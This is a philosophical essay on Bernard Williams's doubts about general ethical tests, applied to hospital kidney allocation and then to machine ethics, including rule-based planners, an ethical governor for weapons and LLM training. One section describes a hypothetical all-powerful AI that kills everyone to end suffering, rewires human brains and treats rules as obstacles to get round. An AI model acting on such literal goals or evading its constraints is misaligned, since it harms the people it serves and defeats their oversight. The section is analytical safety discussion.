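Williams traces the general difficulty to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), who criticised Kant's morality as abstract. Hegel contrasted it with *Sittlichkeit*, an ethical life expressed in a community's customs that makes particular sense to its members. This raises the question of how anyone can criticise those customs, or rank one community's above another's. Hegel answered that history moves towards greater human self-consciousness. According to Williams, few people trust this answer now, apart from some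 extravagantly optimistic Marxists. Williams accepts Hegel's problem but not his solution, and thinks we should ask how people can extend a way of life they already have, rather than how to apply a universal programme.

For example, a hospital that starts treating immigrants who speak little English may ask their children to interpret. The staff notice that a son who translates his mother's symptoms learns things she would never have told him. They extend their idea of confidentiality to cover this, and hire interpreters. Some mothers complain that they want their sons in the room, so the staff start asking each patient what she prefers. The staff make these changes without needing a theory. But without Hegel's view of history, they have no guarantee that their next change will be an improvement.

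### Judging lives that nobody can now live

Some people respond to deep differences with relativism, the view that beliefs that seem to conflict are each acceptable in their own place. The Greek thinker Protagoras held that the same wind is cold for one person and warm for another, so the two don't really disagree. A relativist about ethics might say that human sacrifice is right for those who practise it and wrong for us.

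Williams rejects this simple version (pp. 158–159). People who have never thought of any society but their own have had no reason to build "for us" into the meaning of "wrong". When they meet another society, they react with the ideas they have. If they are horrified to see a priest kill a captive, they need not have misunderstood the ritual, because the priest has deliberately killed a captive. Nor can a relativist consistently tell everyone to tolerate everyone else's values equally, since that would be a moral rule for all societies.

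Still, Williams thinks that once people understand why outlooks differ, it is inadequate for them to say only that they are right and everyone else is wrong. He distinguishes real from notional confrontations between outlooks (pp. 160–161). A confrontation is real if there is a group of people for whom each outlook is a real option. An outlook is a real option for people if they already have it, or could adopt it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. In a notional confrontation, people know about both outlooks, but at least one isn't a real option for them.

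Nobody today can live as a medieval samurai. An enthusiast can buy the sword and learn the manners, but he has no lord to serve. Sometimes people can move between two ways of life in only one direction. Members of a surviving traditional society can take up some version of modern technological life, but the rest of us can't take up theirs, however much we long to.

Williams's relativism of distance holds that words such as "right" and "wrong" apply to an outlook only in a real confrontation, not in a notional one. He contrasts this with science. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Nobody could seriously work with that theory now, but we can still say that it is false.

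This relativism applies only to whole outlooks, so we can still call a man who lived long ago brave or cruel, although Williams warns that we often misunderstand such people when we take them out of their society. It also doesn't exempt any present-day society from judgment, because he thinks all confrontations between present-day cultures are real, so a government that tortures its critics can't defend itself by appealing to distance.

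It isn't obvious, though, why our inability to become samurai should stop us from judging their code. One answer is that people judge ways of life partly to decide how to live, and nobody now has to decide whether to be a samurai. But people also judge a code to say what was done to those who suffered under it, and that reason applies however long ago they suffered.

This worry is greatest about justice, and Williams partly shares it (pp. 165–167). He feels some pressure to say that modern standards, such as equal rights, don't apply to the hierarchical societies of the past. But we can call a whole society "unjust" without deciding whether anyone was to blame. Those societies also had their own ideas of justice, from which ours descend. And, as with caste, we can ask whether people accepted their hierarchies only because of the power behind them. He concludes only that justice may be an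 exception to the relativism of distance. If it is, his doctrine still allows the judgements people most want to make about the past. Otherwise, we can't call medieval society unjust to its serfs, which is much harder to believe.

### Can reflection destroy knowledge?

Comparing our way of life with others can also change what we are able to think. Williams argues that in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge (pp. 148 and 167), and he later gave chastity as an example. Three hundred years ago, villagers largely agreed on when to call someone chaste and could correct one another's mistakes, so some of them knew that a particular neighbour was chaste. Later, people asked whether anyone's worth should depend on being chaste, and many gave the concept up. Those who gave it up can report what the villagers believed but can't share the belief, because they no longer think in those terms.

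The villagers had a kind of knowledge that helped them find their way around their social world, and it is no longer available to us. Their beliefs haven't become false, and we haven't discovered that they never knew what they claimed to know. Williams expects people to replace this knowledge with more abstract thoughts about what is right. He doubts that these can be knowledge in the same way, because the facts don't settle when to use "right" as they settled when to use "chaste".

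Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, defends this claim in part, though he had argued against it in 1991. He argues that someone can recognise a belief as knowledge even if she can't hold it herself, because she can talk about a concept without using it, much as she can mention a word without using it. He compares the change in our ethical position with a change in time. In 1960 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can't truly make the same judgement now. He admits that the comparison is inexact, since we still have all the concepts needed to make that judgement, even though it would now be false.

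Moore finds it harder to explain why people can't take up an abandoned concept again. He imagines people who draw a distinction because they think it matches a genetic one, and then learn that the genetic difference doesn't exist. They could hardly go back to drawing the distinction with any confidence while they remembered why they had stopped. Mathematicians, by contrast, could revive Euclidean geometry if everyone had abandoned it, because its concepts don't commit anybody to action. Moore is much more sceptical about this part of Williams's doctrine. He leaves open what sort of impossibility this is, and whether we could make ethical knowledge less vulnerable.

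His caution seems right. The genetic example works because the concept depended on a false belief. But people may also drop a concept merely because they learn that others manage without it, and nothing in that discovery prevents them from returning to it. A young man who finds his father's talk of honour quaint may want to use the word again twenty years later, when a colleague betrays him to get a promotion.

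The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised another difficulty in a review of Williams's book in The New York Review of Books in July 1986. Williams writes as if reflective people had to work with abstract words such as "right" and "ought". But he also accepts that we criticise some of our ideas while relying on others, like sailors repairing a ship at sea. Someone may give up "chaste" because she thinks the old rules were cruel and hypocritical, and "cruel" is as thick a concept as "chaste". If so, reflection can destroy some ethical knowledge while using the rest.

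Williams can accept much of this, since he agrees that some thick concepts survive reflection. He also thinks that having ethical knowledge isn't always best, and few women would want to live among people who had the villagers' knowledge. He thinks people who lose some ethical knowledge may come to understand history and human nature better.

### Confidence

People who find no proof that their way of life is best still have to live by some ethical convictions. Williams rejects two accounts of these convictions (pp. 169–170). The first is that they are a form of certainty, which only knowledge can provide. But a general faith in certainty doesn't help people who can't agree about what to be certain of. The second is that they are decisions to adopt certain principles. But a conviction has to come to a person in some way, and she doesn't have one if she thinks she simply chose it. If she is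 uncertain about ethics, she will also be uncertain what to decide.

Williams's alternative is confidence, which he describes as basically a social phenomenon. The bus driver's doctor is confident about keeping secrets. Her teachers took it for granted that doctors keep them, her colleagues keep them too, and her patients rely on it, so she rarely has to defend the practice, even to herself. If she moved to a hospital where everyone gossiped, she might go on keeping secrets, but she would be much more conscious of doing so as a principle of her own. Williams thinks it is a social and psychological question which institutions and kinds of upbringing produce confidence, and that philosophy can't answer it. He also thinks confidence is only one good among others, and that a society can give up too much for it.

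Some people fear that if we stop believing in an objective foundation for ethics, we will ignore our standards whenever they are inconvenient. Hart says we know too little moral psychology to be sure, but he expects this risk to be greatest for people who base all their ethics on a general principle or on the will of God. A man who sees nothing wrong with torturing a child except that God forbids it has no reason left to refrain if he loses his faith. Hart thinks a moralist is in a similar position if he needs a wider principle before he can count the child's agony as reason enough. This is plausible, although Hart offers no evidence. If he is right, people who want their convictions to last would do better to base them on particular wrongs than on a theory.

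### Agreement under threat

Confidence comes more easily when other people agree, but it matters how they came to agree. Williams imagines Martians who threaten to destroy the earth unless human beings largely agree on one form of ethical life (pp. 171–172). Human beings might manage this in a couple of generations, perhaps with the help of Martian technology. Everybody would have had a strong interest in agreeing, but their agreement wouldn't show that they had found a good way to live. To maintain it, the Martians would have to keep people frightened, destroy their power to reflect, or give them a myth that justified the arrangement. If the system ran well without any of these, it would be a satisfactory way of life, but the reason would be that people could live in it stably and reflectively, not that the Martians had once threatened them.

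The example suggests how to tell confidence from complacency. A confident doctor can listen to a daughter's complaint, think it over, and go on keeping secrets, while a complacent one refuses to take her call. Social support isn't enough for confidence, since slave-owners had plenty of it. Williams wants confidence to come from strength and not from self-deception or dogmatism, and he warns against trying to produce it by suppressing argument.

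This separates two ways of holding a belief but not true beliefs from false ones, because people can listen to every objection and misjudge them all. A critic might also say that Williams has now given a general test, namely whether people could live by an outlook stably while reflecting on it. But he uses this to judge whole ways of life, and he allows that more than one might be satisfactory. He also doesn't think that a belief must be true because it belongs to a good life (p. 154).

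Smyth raises a harder problem with an example from the philosopher Edward Craig. Some people in constant danger set up a ruler to keep them safe. When a rebellion breaks out, he orders them into battle. If they are loyal only because he keeps them safe, their best course is to desert, but then he can't keep anybody safe. They need to be loyal without constantly checking whether their loyalty serves its purpose. Smyth infers that no human institution can be fully transparent to its participants.

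If that is right, even confident people sometimes have to leave certain questions alone. A soldier may have thought about his loyalty in peacetime and remember what he concluded, so this need not be self-deception. But Williams rejected Hare's similar account of the "cool hour", so he needs to explain why his confident people are in a better position than Hare's.

### Values for future generations

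Williams also applies the relativism of distance to the future (pp. 172–173). Our confrontation with a society centuries from now is purely notional, but we have some responsibility for its values because we can try to influence them. Suppose we could reliably fix our values in later generations. Williams thinks that to do so with confidence, we would have to be convinced that our values were objective, as well as having confidence in them. He regards that conviction as a mistake. He concludes that we should not try to "seal determinate values" into future society, but should leave people the resources for an adequate life, our knowledge, and the practice of free inquiry. We can try to pass on more than this to our own children, because wanting others to share one's values is part of having those values.

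Williams recognises that free inquiry isn't neutral. A society devoted to what John Stuart Mill called experiments in living rules out some forms of life, which could include those most worth living. So if we follow Williams's advice and restrict ourselves to free inquiry, we still shape the future in a particular direction.

A more serious objection is that Williams demands too much of people who want to prevent future suffering. If we could make sure that nobody ever tortured a child again, the pain this would prevent would be a good reason to do so. It is hard to see why we would first need to be convinced that ethics is objective, especially as Williams doesn't demand this before we interfere with a torturer today. His advice is much more convincing about ideals of work or marriage, because people in very different circumstances may need different ideals.

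### Two patients and one kidney

Sometimes people share nearly all their ethical ideas and still can't tell what to do. For example, a hospital committee might have one kidney and two suitable patients. A young woman would gain 20 years of life from the kidney and has waited one year. An older man would gain 8 years and has waited six.

If a year of life is worth the same to each of them, a simple welfare test favours the woman by 12 years. A utilitarian would also count the man's distress and any loss of public trust in the waiting list. These would reverse the verdict only if together they outweighed the 12 extra years.

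The committee's shared ideas support giving the kidney to either patient. The woman arguably needs it more because she has more life to lose, but the man may need it sooner. Fairness seems to favour him because he has waited his turn for six years, yet it may also favour her because she has had less of her life. The members may all accept these points and still be evenly divided.

If the decision concerned only the committee's members, they could each rely on judgement. But a public body needs principles it can state, as Cueni and Queloz argued. Suppose the committee counts each year of waiting as equal to *w* years of life gained, and gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score. The woman scores 20 + *w* and the man 8 + 6*w*, so their scores are equal when *w* is 2.4.

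| Value of a year's wait (*w*) | Woman's score | Man's score | Who gets the kidney? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple welfare test) | 20 | 8 | The woman |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | The woman |
| 3 | 23 | 26 | The man |

The committee has a good reason not to set *w* at zero. On the simple welfare test, the man loses to every newcomer who would gain more than eight years, so if enough of them join the list, he will wait until he dies. If *w* is 3, he ties with a newcomer who would gain 20 years once he has waited four years longer, because 8 + 3 × 4 = 20. The members can see the value of this without a general theory, since most people think that everyone who joins a queue should have some chance of reaching the front. But they can't work out from their shared ideas whether *w* should be 2 or 3, and in this case the choice determines who gets the kidney.

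The committee needs an explicit standard for allocating kidneys, but it doesn't need a general test of correctness for ethics. It must be able to say publicly which facts count, how much, and why it gives any weight to waiting. It should publish the rule before it knows who will benefit, and say what it ignores, such as a patient's job or friendship with the surgeon. It doesn't have to prove that 3 is the only correct value of *w*, but it should be able to explain why it chose that figure and let patients challenge the choice.

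A utilitarian may rightly object that the committee chose its figure somewhat arbitrarily and that somebody will lose years of life as a result. The simple welfare test avoids this, but only by assuming that nothing except welfare counts, which the man can dispute.

### Hart's complaint and Parfit's hope

When the committee someday revises its rule, it will need to know what would make a new one better. Hart found that readers of Williams's book often have to suppress questions of this sort, such as in what direction people's practices should develop if they give up constructing ethical theories. But he adds that anyone who pressed for a general account of what should replace the morality Williams criticises would miss much of the book's point.

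Williams thinks theorists misunderstand him when they ask what he would put in place of their formulations (pp. 200–201). In his view, people have to discover how to be truthful to their existing society while criticising it, and they can do so only through reflective living. Nobody can state the answer in advance, except very vaguely. Hart sees a large task here for philosophers, who should bring together whatever historical and social knowledge can give insight into how our institutions work.

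Williams is right that one can reject a formula without having another to offer. He also gives people some direction, since he wants them to expose institutions that depend on deceit and to keep inquiry free. The committee could use that advice to find out whether poor patients take longer than rich ones to get on the waiting list, which might matter more than the exact value of *w*. But the advice mainly helps people find faults. When the committee has corrected every fault it can find, it will still have two patients and one kidney. Williams can then only tell it to use its judgement, and to that extent Hart's complaint is justified.

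Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who commented on a draft of Williams's book, hoped that theory could do more. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that non-religious ethics was still too young for anyone to predict whether people would come to agree. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. If he is right, disagreement between these theories gives us less reason to give up on a general test.

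People who reach the same result by independent routes have some reason to trust it, as two surveyors do when they measure a hill with different instruments and get the same height. Parfit's routes aren't fully independent, because he revised the theories before comparing them and judged the revisions partly by moral convictions that many of their defenders share. Williams argued in 1985 that scientific agreement supports a claim to truth when the truth of the beliefs helps to explain why people came to agree. He saw no hope of explaining agreement on general ethical truths in that way (pp. 151–152). He doesn't prove that such an explanation is impossible, but Parfit would need to show more than that the theories fit together.

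Even if Parfit's three theories agree, they may support only the principle that both waiting and years of life should count, and leave the committee to choose *w*. Their agreement would still help the committee answer a patient from another country who complained that it gives weight to waiting only because people here like queues. The committee could offer him a reason that doesn't depend on local custom, whereas Williams would have it look for something that the patient and its members already share.

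## Can a general ethical test be written into a machine?

A hospital committee can argue about how much a year on the waiting list should count and settle the figure by a vote. If the committee leaves the choice of patients to a computer program, someone still has to enter the figure. That person would find a general test of correctness very useful, because they could work out the figure from it.

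Williams was writing about how people reflect, so applying his argument to machines is an inference, and not a simple one. He thinks people can do without a general test because they have much else to rely on, including clear cases, thick concepts and knowledge of how people live. A machine that has none of this may need an explicit standard even if people don't. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) mentions a problem called "Cake or Death", in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. Moral philosophers wouldn't consider this a dilemma, but a machine faces it when its programmers forget to cover the case.

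### Why designers want a stated standard

A program that chooses between options needs a criterion for comparing them. A route planner can compare routes by time, but if it should also consider the risk to pedestrians, somebody has to give it a number or a rule for that risk. Charisi and colleagues write, "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms."

Designers also want something that other people can inspect. We license surgeons and drivers after examining them, and users, regulators and insurers will want similar assurance about a machine that nobody directly controls. If the machine is built on stated rules, engineers can sometimes prove that it follows them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a system called Ethan, which chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. Each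 plan lists any collision it would cause and any rule of the air it would break, and a stated policy ranks these by severity. Ethan's designers used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, to verify that it picks a plan that breaks a principle only when all the others are worse.

"Worse" here means worse according to the policy. The proof shows that Ethan follows the policy's ranking, but not that the ranking is right. These reasons support having an explicit standard for the choices a particular machine makes, but they don't support a general test, since a standard for aircraft needn't cover lies or broken promises.

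### What engineers have built

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed attempts to build ethics into machines. It included only machines that somebody had built or had described in enough detail to build, and found 49 papers on 48 of them. Most were top-down, which means that the designers translated existing ethical knowledge, such as a theory, into instructions. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples instead.

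About half of the papers used a single type of theory. Fifteen relied on rules or duties and nine on consequences, but only two on particularism and none on virtue ethics alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain the imbalance by saying that general rules are easier to program than sensitivity to unforeseen cases. About a quarter of the papers combined theories, often by having the system follow rules and turn to consequences when the rules conflicted. More than half of the papers reported only an informal evaluation or none. The field had no agreed benchmarks, partly because people didn't agree on what the correct answers were.

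The American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues produced one of the earliest designs, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. It blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. If an attack passes, the governor searches for the weapon and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least damage to anything else. The design assumes that the machine can tell a soldier from a farmer. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, adds that no known governor could judge whether an attack was proportionate, as the laws of war require.

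The Bristol Robotics Laboratory produced a consequentialist design. The robot simulates the outcome of each option and scores it by how close people come to danger, how close the robot itself comes to danger, and how near it gets to its goal. It then chooses the option with the highest weighted total. Nallur warns that this makes the robot's ethics very fragile, because a single typing error in the scoring could reverse its priorities.

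Nearly all the consequentialist machines in the survey used act utilitarianism. This is strange, because Hare's reasons against calculating in everyday life apply even more to a small robot with a crude picture of the world than to people. A utilitarian designer could do the calculating in advance and give the robot simple rules that usually work out well. Williams's objection to Hare would be weaker for such a robot, because a robot that merely follows a rule has no commitment to it that the designer's reasons could undermine. His objection to secrecy would still apply if the robot's patients didn't know what its rules were for.

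### When the theories disagree

Designers who can't decide between ethical theories may want to use several. One method is to give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and choose the act with the best average score, weighted by credence. Suppose a hospital program can share patients' records with researchers without asking the patients. Sharing scores 10 on a welfare theory and −30 on a rights theory, and not sharing scores 0 on both.

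If the designers have a credence of 0.8 in the welfare theory and 0.2 in the rights theory, sharing scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the program shares the records. At credences of 0.7 and 0.3, sharing scores 7 − 9 = −2, and the program keeps them private. The verdict changes at a credence of 0.75 in the welfare theory. Neither theory supplies these credences, because neither includes a claim about how likely it is to be true.

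The scores are no easier to justify. If the designers score the violation of rights at −15 instead of −30, sharing also wins at 0.7 and 0.3, with a total of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. To choose between −15 and −30, they have to know how many units of welfare a right is worth. But utilitarians deny that rights have any worth of their own, and many defenders of rights deny that anyone can trade them for welfare.

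*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that doesn't use credences. Stakeholders such as the system's owners, its regulators and the people it affects choose the theories and may rank some above others or rank them equally. The planner then uses a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection. It goes through each way a decision could turn out and checks whether, in hindsight, the decision was a mistake given what was known at the time. For example, suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. People could later blame the company for making the beauty product and passing up that chance, but not for researching the drug and failing, because the risk was worth taking.

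The planner first discards any plan that another plan matches on every theory and beats on at least one. It then checks each possible outcome of the remaining plans against each theory. There is an objection to an outcome if, by the theory's standard, a different plan could have led to a better outcome and was also the better bet. The objection doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory favours the original plan. For each plan, the planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of theories under which an objection remains, then adds up the results. It chooses the plan with the lowest total, which Kolker and colleagues call its non-acceptability.

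They tested this on a story about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. A new supply will arrive in 200 minutes, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. His neighbour Carla has some. He can search her house for it, with a 0.2 chance of being caught, and he can leave money. If he takes the insulin, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in every ten minutes until he can replace it. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

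| Theories used | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, level | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Waits at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steals | 0 |
| Both, level, and a ban on stealing | Steals | 0.237 |
| Both, and a ban on stealing without compensation | Steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues say that the first result matches intuition, since Hal's life is in greater danger. They think the 0.109 probably reflects cases in which he steals the insulin and dies anyway. But their own results suggest otherwise, because the figure falls to 0 when Hal's welfare ranks first, so his theory gives no grounds for objecting to the theft. The 0.109 must come from Carla's theory, which gives grounds for objecting only when she is worse off.

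Adding the ban raises the figure by 0.128. That is also the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute steps without insulin and isn't caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8), so it is probably the chance that he gets as far as stealing anything. The larger sum has a 0.3 chance of not covering the cost of the insulin, and 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 comes to 0.147, the figure in the last row. (The published results list Carla's theory as ranked lower in that run, but the figure fits only if it was level.)

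If this reading is right, the planner counts how likely an objection is and ignores how serious it is. The theft adds more to the total than Carla's death does because it is slightly more likely. Each additional theory that forbids stealing would add another 0.128, even if it did so for the same reason as the first. So the planner does weight theories, giving equal weight to those of equal rank. The ranking matters even more. With Carla ranked first, Hal has to stay at home and almost certainly die, because any risk to her rules out the theft.

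The method does make these choices visible, and anyone can rerun it with different ones. Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But Kolker and colleagues expect the method's time and memory needs to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and they recommend using it only for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

### A genie that takes ethics literally

Hal's planner can do little harm with a bad theory, but Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, ask what would happen if a machine had nearly unlimited power. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. The genie can reach its goals in ways nobody expects, and it takes instructions literally, without the common sense people rely on when they ask one another for things.

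Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that no moral theory yet devised would be safe to give to a powerful machine. A machine told to maximise pleasure may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the same pleasant experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it can painlessly kill everybody. If asked to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may find it easier to rewire our brains so that we want only to lie on the ground. A rule such as "do not harm humans" needs a definition of harm, and defining harm as neurological pain leads to the same kind of problem as maximising pleasure. The machine would also treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle and look for a way round it. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they can't show that every theory would be unsafe, and they list more than a dozen that they don't examine, including rule utilitarianism, Hare's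 two-level utilitarianism and contractarian theories.

Their examples contain two kinds of failure. When a machine maximises a reward signal that its designers took to be pleasure, a hedonist can say that the designers described pleasure badly. She can't say this about a machine that kills everyone to end suffering, because dead people don't suffer. That machine has applied the theory correctly, and the theory itself horrifies us. This argument can't refute a utilitarian who accepts such results, because it relies on our reaction to them. But most people who want to build such a machine would want one whose results they could accept.

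The argument works best against theories that pick one quantity and maximise it. Williams pointed out that a utilitarian needs the further intuition that nothing else counts, and an unlimited optimiser shows what acting on that intuition could involve. A contractualist can easily object to having his brain rewired, since people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. But a machine that follows instructions literally couldn't apply "reasonably" unless somebody spelled out what is reasonable, and that definition would probably have gaps too.

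Muehlhauser and Helm also had in mind a machine whose goals someone writes down exactly. Today's most capable systems get much of their behaviour from training, so the danger they described doesn't apply directly to these systems. But they distrusted training as well, because a machine may learn the wrong lesson from its examples and will meet situations unlike any of them. They concluded that goals have to be explicit to be safe, although every explicit goal they had tried had failed.

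### What people would want if they knew more

Their solution is to specify a process instead of a theory. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already suggested one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful machine should act on the wishes humanity would have if we knew more, thought faster, and "were more the people we wished we were".

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known. In another case, Fred plans to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. He also hopes one day to hate nobody, and if he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

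The machine would have to keep track of three problems. Fred's future wishes may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls spread. They may contradict each other, which he calls muddle. They may also be so distant from his present wishes that he couldn't understand them. The more of these problems there are, the less the machine should do, and it should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the machine shouldn't make us eat it, though it might stop us from destroying all cheesecake. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down.

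Extrapolating people's values avoids some of what Williams feared about fixing our values for future generations, because the machine is supposed to leave open the questions that people haven't yet settled. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour the approach, compare its result to reflective equilibrium, and it has the same difficulties. Computer models of reflective equilibrium can reach different conclusions from the same starting beliefs. A man who cares only about his clan may also know every relevant fact, think as fast as anyone, and have no wish to be different, so extrapolation might not change his values. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves list many open questions, including whose values to extrapolate, by what method, and whether the results would converge.

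When people disagree, Yudkowsky mostly wants the machine to hold back. That is sensible when the choice is whether to remake the world, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients can't wait until people's wishes agree. It is also unclear whether people should accept the machine's account of what they want. Yudkowsky himself says that a helpful person shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because we are bad at such guesses and too fond of running other people's lives. He thought different precautions applied to machines. But if Fred has heard the machine's reasons and still disagrees, he may fairly ask why its guess about what a better Fred would want should override him.

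This would be a general test if its defenders claim that an ethical belief is correct whenever our improved selves would hold it, but not if they claim only that a machine built this way would be safer than one that maximises pleasure.

### Fair ways of choosing

The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed in 2020 that designers look for fair principles for choosing a machine's values, instead of trying to find out which moral theory is true. He returned to the idea with Geoff Keeling in 2025. The change of question is attractive, because people who will never agree about abortion or God may still agree on how to settle what a shared machine should do. They are in much the position of the people Williams thought an ethical theory would suit, who have to share a society and want principles they can state in public. (The comparison is an inference, since Williams didn't have machines in mind.)

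Fairness can be the standard for choosing which values to put into a machine without being a general test of what is right. A woman who loses a fair vote can accept that the hospital's program should follow the result and still believe the result is wrong. A critic will say that fairness has become the new general test, since the values in a machine all seem to be judged by whether people chose them fairly. But that would be true only if losing the vote were supposed to show that the woman's belief was mistaken.

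People also disagree about what is fair. In the kidney case, the young woman gets the kidney if a year's wait counts as less than 2.4 years of life, and the older man gets it if a year's wait counts as more. Suppose 55 out of 100 people think it should count as 2 and the other 45 think it should count as 4. The hospital could give everyone an equal say either by letting the majority decide or by taking the average. The majority's figure is 2, so the woman would get the kidney, but the average is 2.9, so the man would get it.

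The hospital might defend a majority vote because it is easier to understand, or an average because it takes some account of the minority. Those are ethical reasons, and the idea of fairness doesn't determine which matters more. People also have to decide who gets a say, and whether anybody speaks for children or for future patients. So a fair procedure leaves people less to agree about, but they must start with some shared idea of how to treat one another fairly.

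### Explicit tests for narrow tasks

People may share enough understanding of a limited task for an explicit standard to work well. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that runaway trolleys are very rare and that experts and the public largely agree on how to behave in many areas of ordinary life. They recommend standards for particular fields, written with the help of experts in each field, and test cases on which those experts agree. Nallur suggests that ethics for particular domains could be a step towards ethical machines, because we don't expect the same behaviour from a car as from a robot that cares for the sick.

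Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry planned to tell car designers that a car must damage property rather than injure a person, and must never classify people by traits such as age or size. But a kidney program that estimates how many years each patient would gain can hardly avoid taking age into account. People can defend both standards, but a single rule about age wouldn't suit both machines.

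An explicit standard is also easier to criticise. If a hospital publishes its formula, a patient can check that the program used the right figures for him, and a journalist can check that nobody's job or address affected the result. Inspectors can run thousands of invented patients through the program before it decides about a real one. They can do this without agreeing on a moral theory. A committee that relied on its own judgement would be much harder to check. Williams was objecting to a standard for the whole of ethics, so his doubts about general tests give a designer no reason to avoid a formula in tasks of this kind.

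The rules need not come from a theory either. GenEth, another system that Dennis and Fisher describe, derived a principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. In one test, a care robot used such a principle to choose among six actions, including reminding a patient to take her medicine, calling a supervisor and recharging itself. The robot used the principle to weigh eight considerations, including harm, the patient's autonomy and its own readiness. The principle divided the possible cases into 13 groups. An engineer can read the principle, and the robot can cite it to explain its actions.

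Somebody still has to tell the machine what is going on. Dennis and Fisher note that most of the systems they surveyed either used very simple methods to recognise a situation's ethical features or were given that information. A rule that a robot should respect a patient's refusal is easy to state, but a patient who pushes her pills away may be refusing treatment, or she may be confused or unable to swallow. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss letting machines support a human decision instead of making it. Here, the robot could report what it has seen and leave the decision to a nurse.

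## Can a machine work from shared ethical understanding instead?

A nurse who sees a patient push her pills away can often tell whether the patient is refusing treatment or can't swallow. She learned the concept of refusal from cases and from colleagues who talked about them, not from a definition. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from cases, but only through data, mostly text. They can comment on a broken promise without anyone first writing an ethical theory into them. That makes them a better prospect than Hal's planner for anyone who wants a machine to work the way Williams thought people do.

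### What a language model picks up from text

Queloz (2025) describes in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* how engineers train such a model. The model starts with random settings and predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text from the internet. After each guess, the training program nudges the settings to make the actual next word more likely. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, learned to continue "the best type of pet is a" with "dog" 59 per cent of the time, "cat" 19 per cent and "horse" less than 1 per cent.

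The text also shows the model how people use ethical words. People write that a doctor betrayed a patient by gossiping about him, but seldom that she betrayed him by telling the pharmacist his dose. A model that predicts such sentences well has probably picked up something of how people use "betray", and it will also have picked up their prejudices.

Engineers then refine the model by training it on good answers that people have chosen or written, and they ask other people to rank the answers it gives. These raters may be told to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the engineers use its scores to adjust the first. In a variant called constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers against a written set of principles. The second model's score only predicts which answers raters would prefer, and raters can prefer an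 incorrect answer, so it is not a general test of correctness, even though it covers every kind of answer.

Companies also publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both combine some fixed prohibitions with considerable room for judgement. One argument for mixing the two is that people can easily check whether a model has broken a fixed rule, and a clever user will find it harder to argue the model out of following one, but no list of rules covers every situation. A ban on helping anyone to make nerve gas would hinder honest users little, but a ban on discussing other people's illnesses would stop a model from helping the bus driver's daughter to work out how to talk to her father.

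### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to teach a machine ethical judgement directly. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes their system, Delphi, a language model that they trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. A user types a short description and Delphi returns a verdict. It rates helping a friend as good, but not helping a friend to spread fake news. In the first version of the paper, human judges accepted up to 92.1 per cent of Delphi's verdicts, against 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a much larger model without this training. The researchers also found that Delphi was prone to biases and inconsistencies.

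The result is impressive for a system that nobody had given a theory of friendship or lying. But it measures agreement with the judges. If the researchers had taken their examples and judges from ancient Rome, Delphi might have scored just as well while approving of leaving unwanted infants to die.

*Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a review of research on language technology, makes a related objection to systems that give ethical advice or verdicts. Their designers train them on descriptions of what people judge and then present the output as a judgement of what is right, so they face the old problem of getting an "ought" from an "is". That is a fair warning about how to read the verdicts, but it is no reason to think nobody could learn ethics this way. The bus driver's doctor learned about confidences largely by watching what her teachers did and hearing what they condemned. But she could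 later decide that her teachers had been wrong about something, whereas if Delphi had learned a prejudice, somebody else would have had to notice it and retrain the system.

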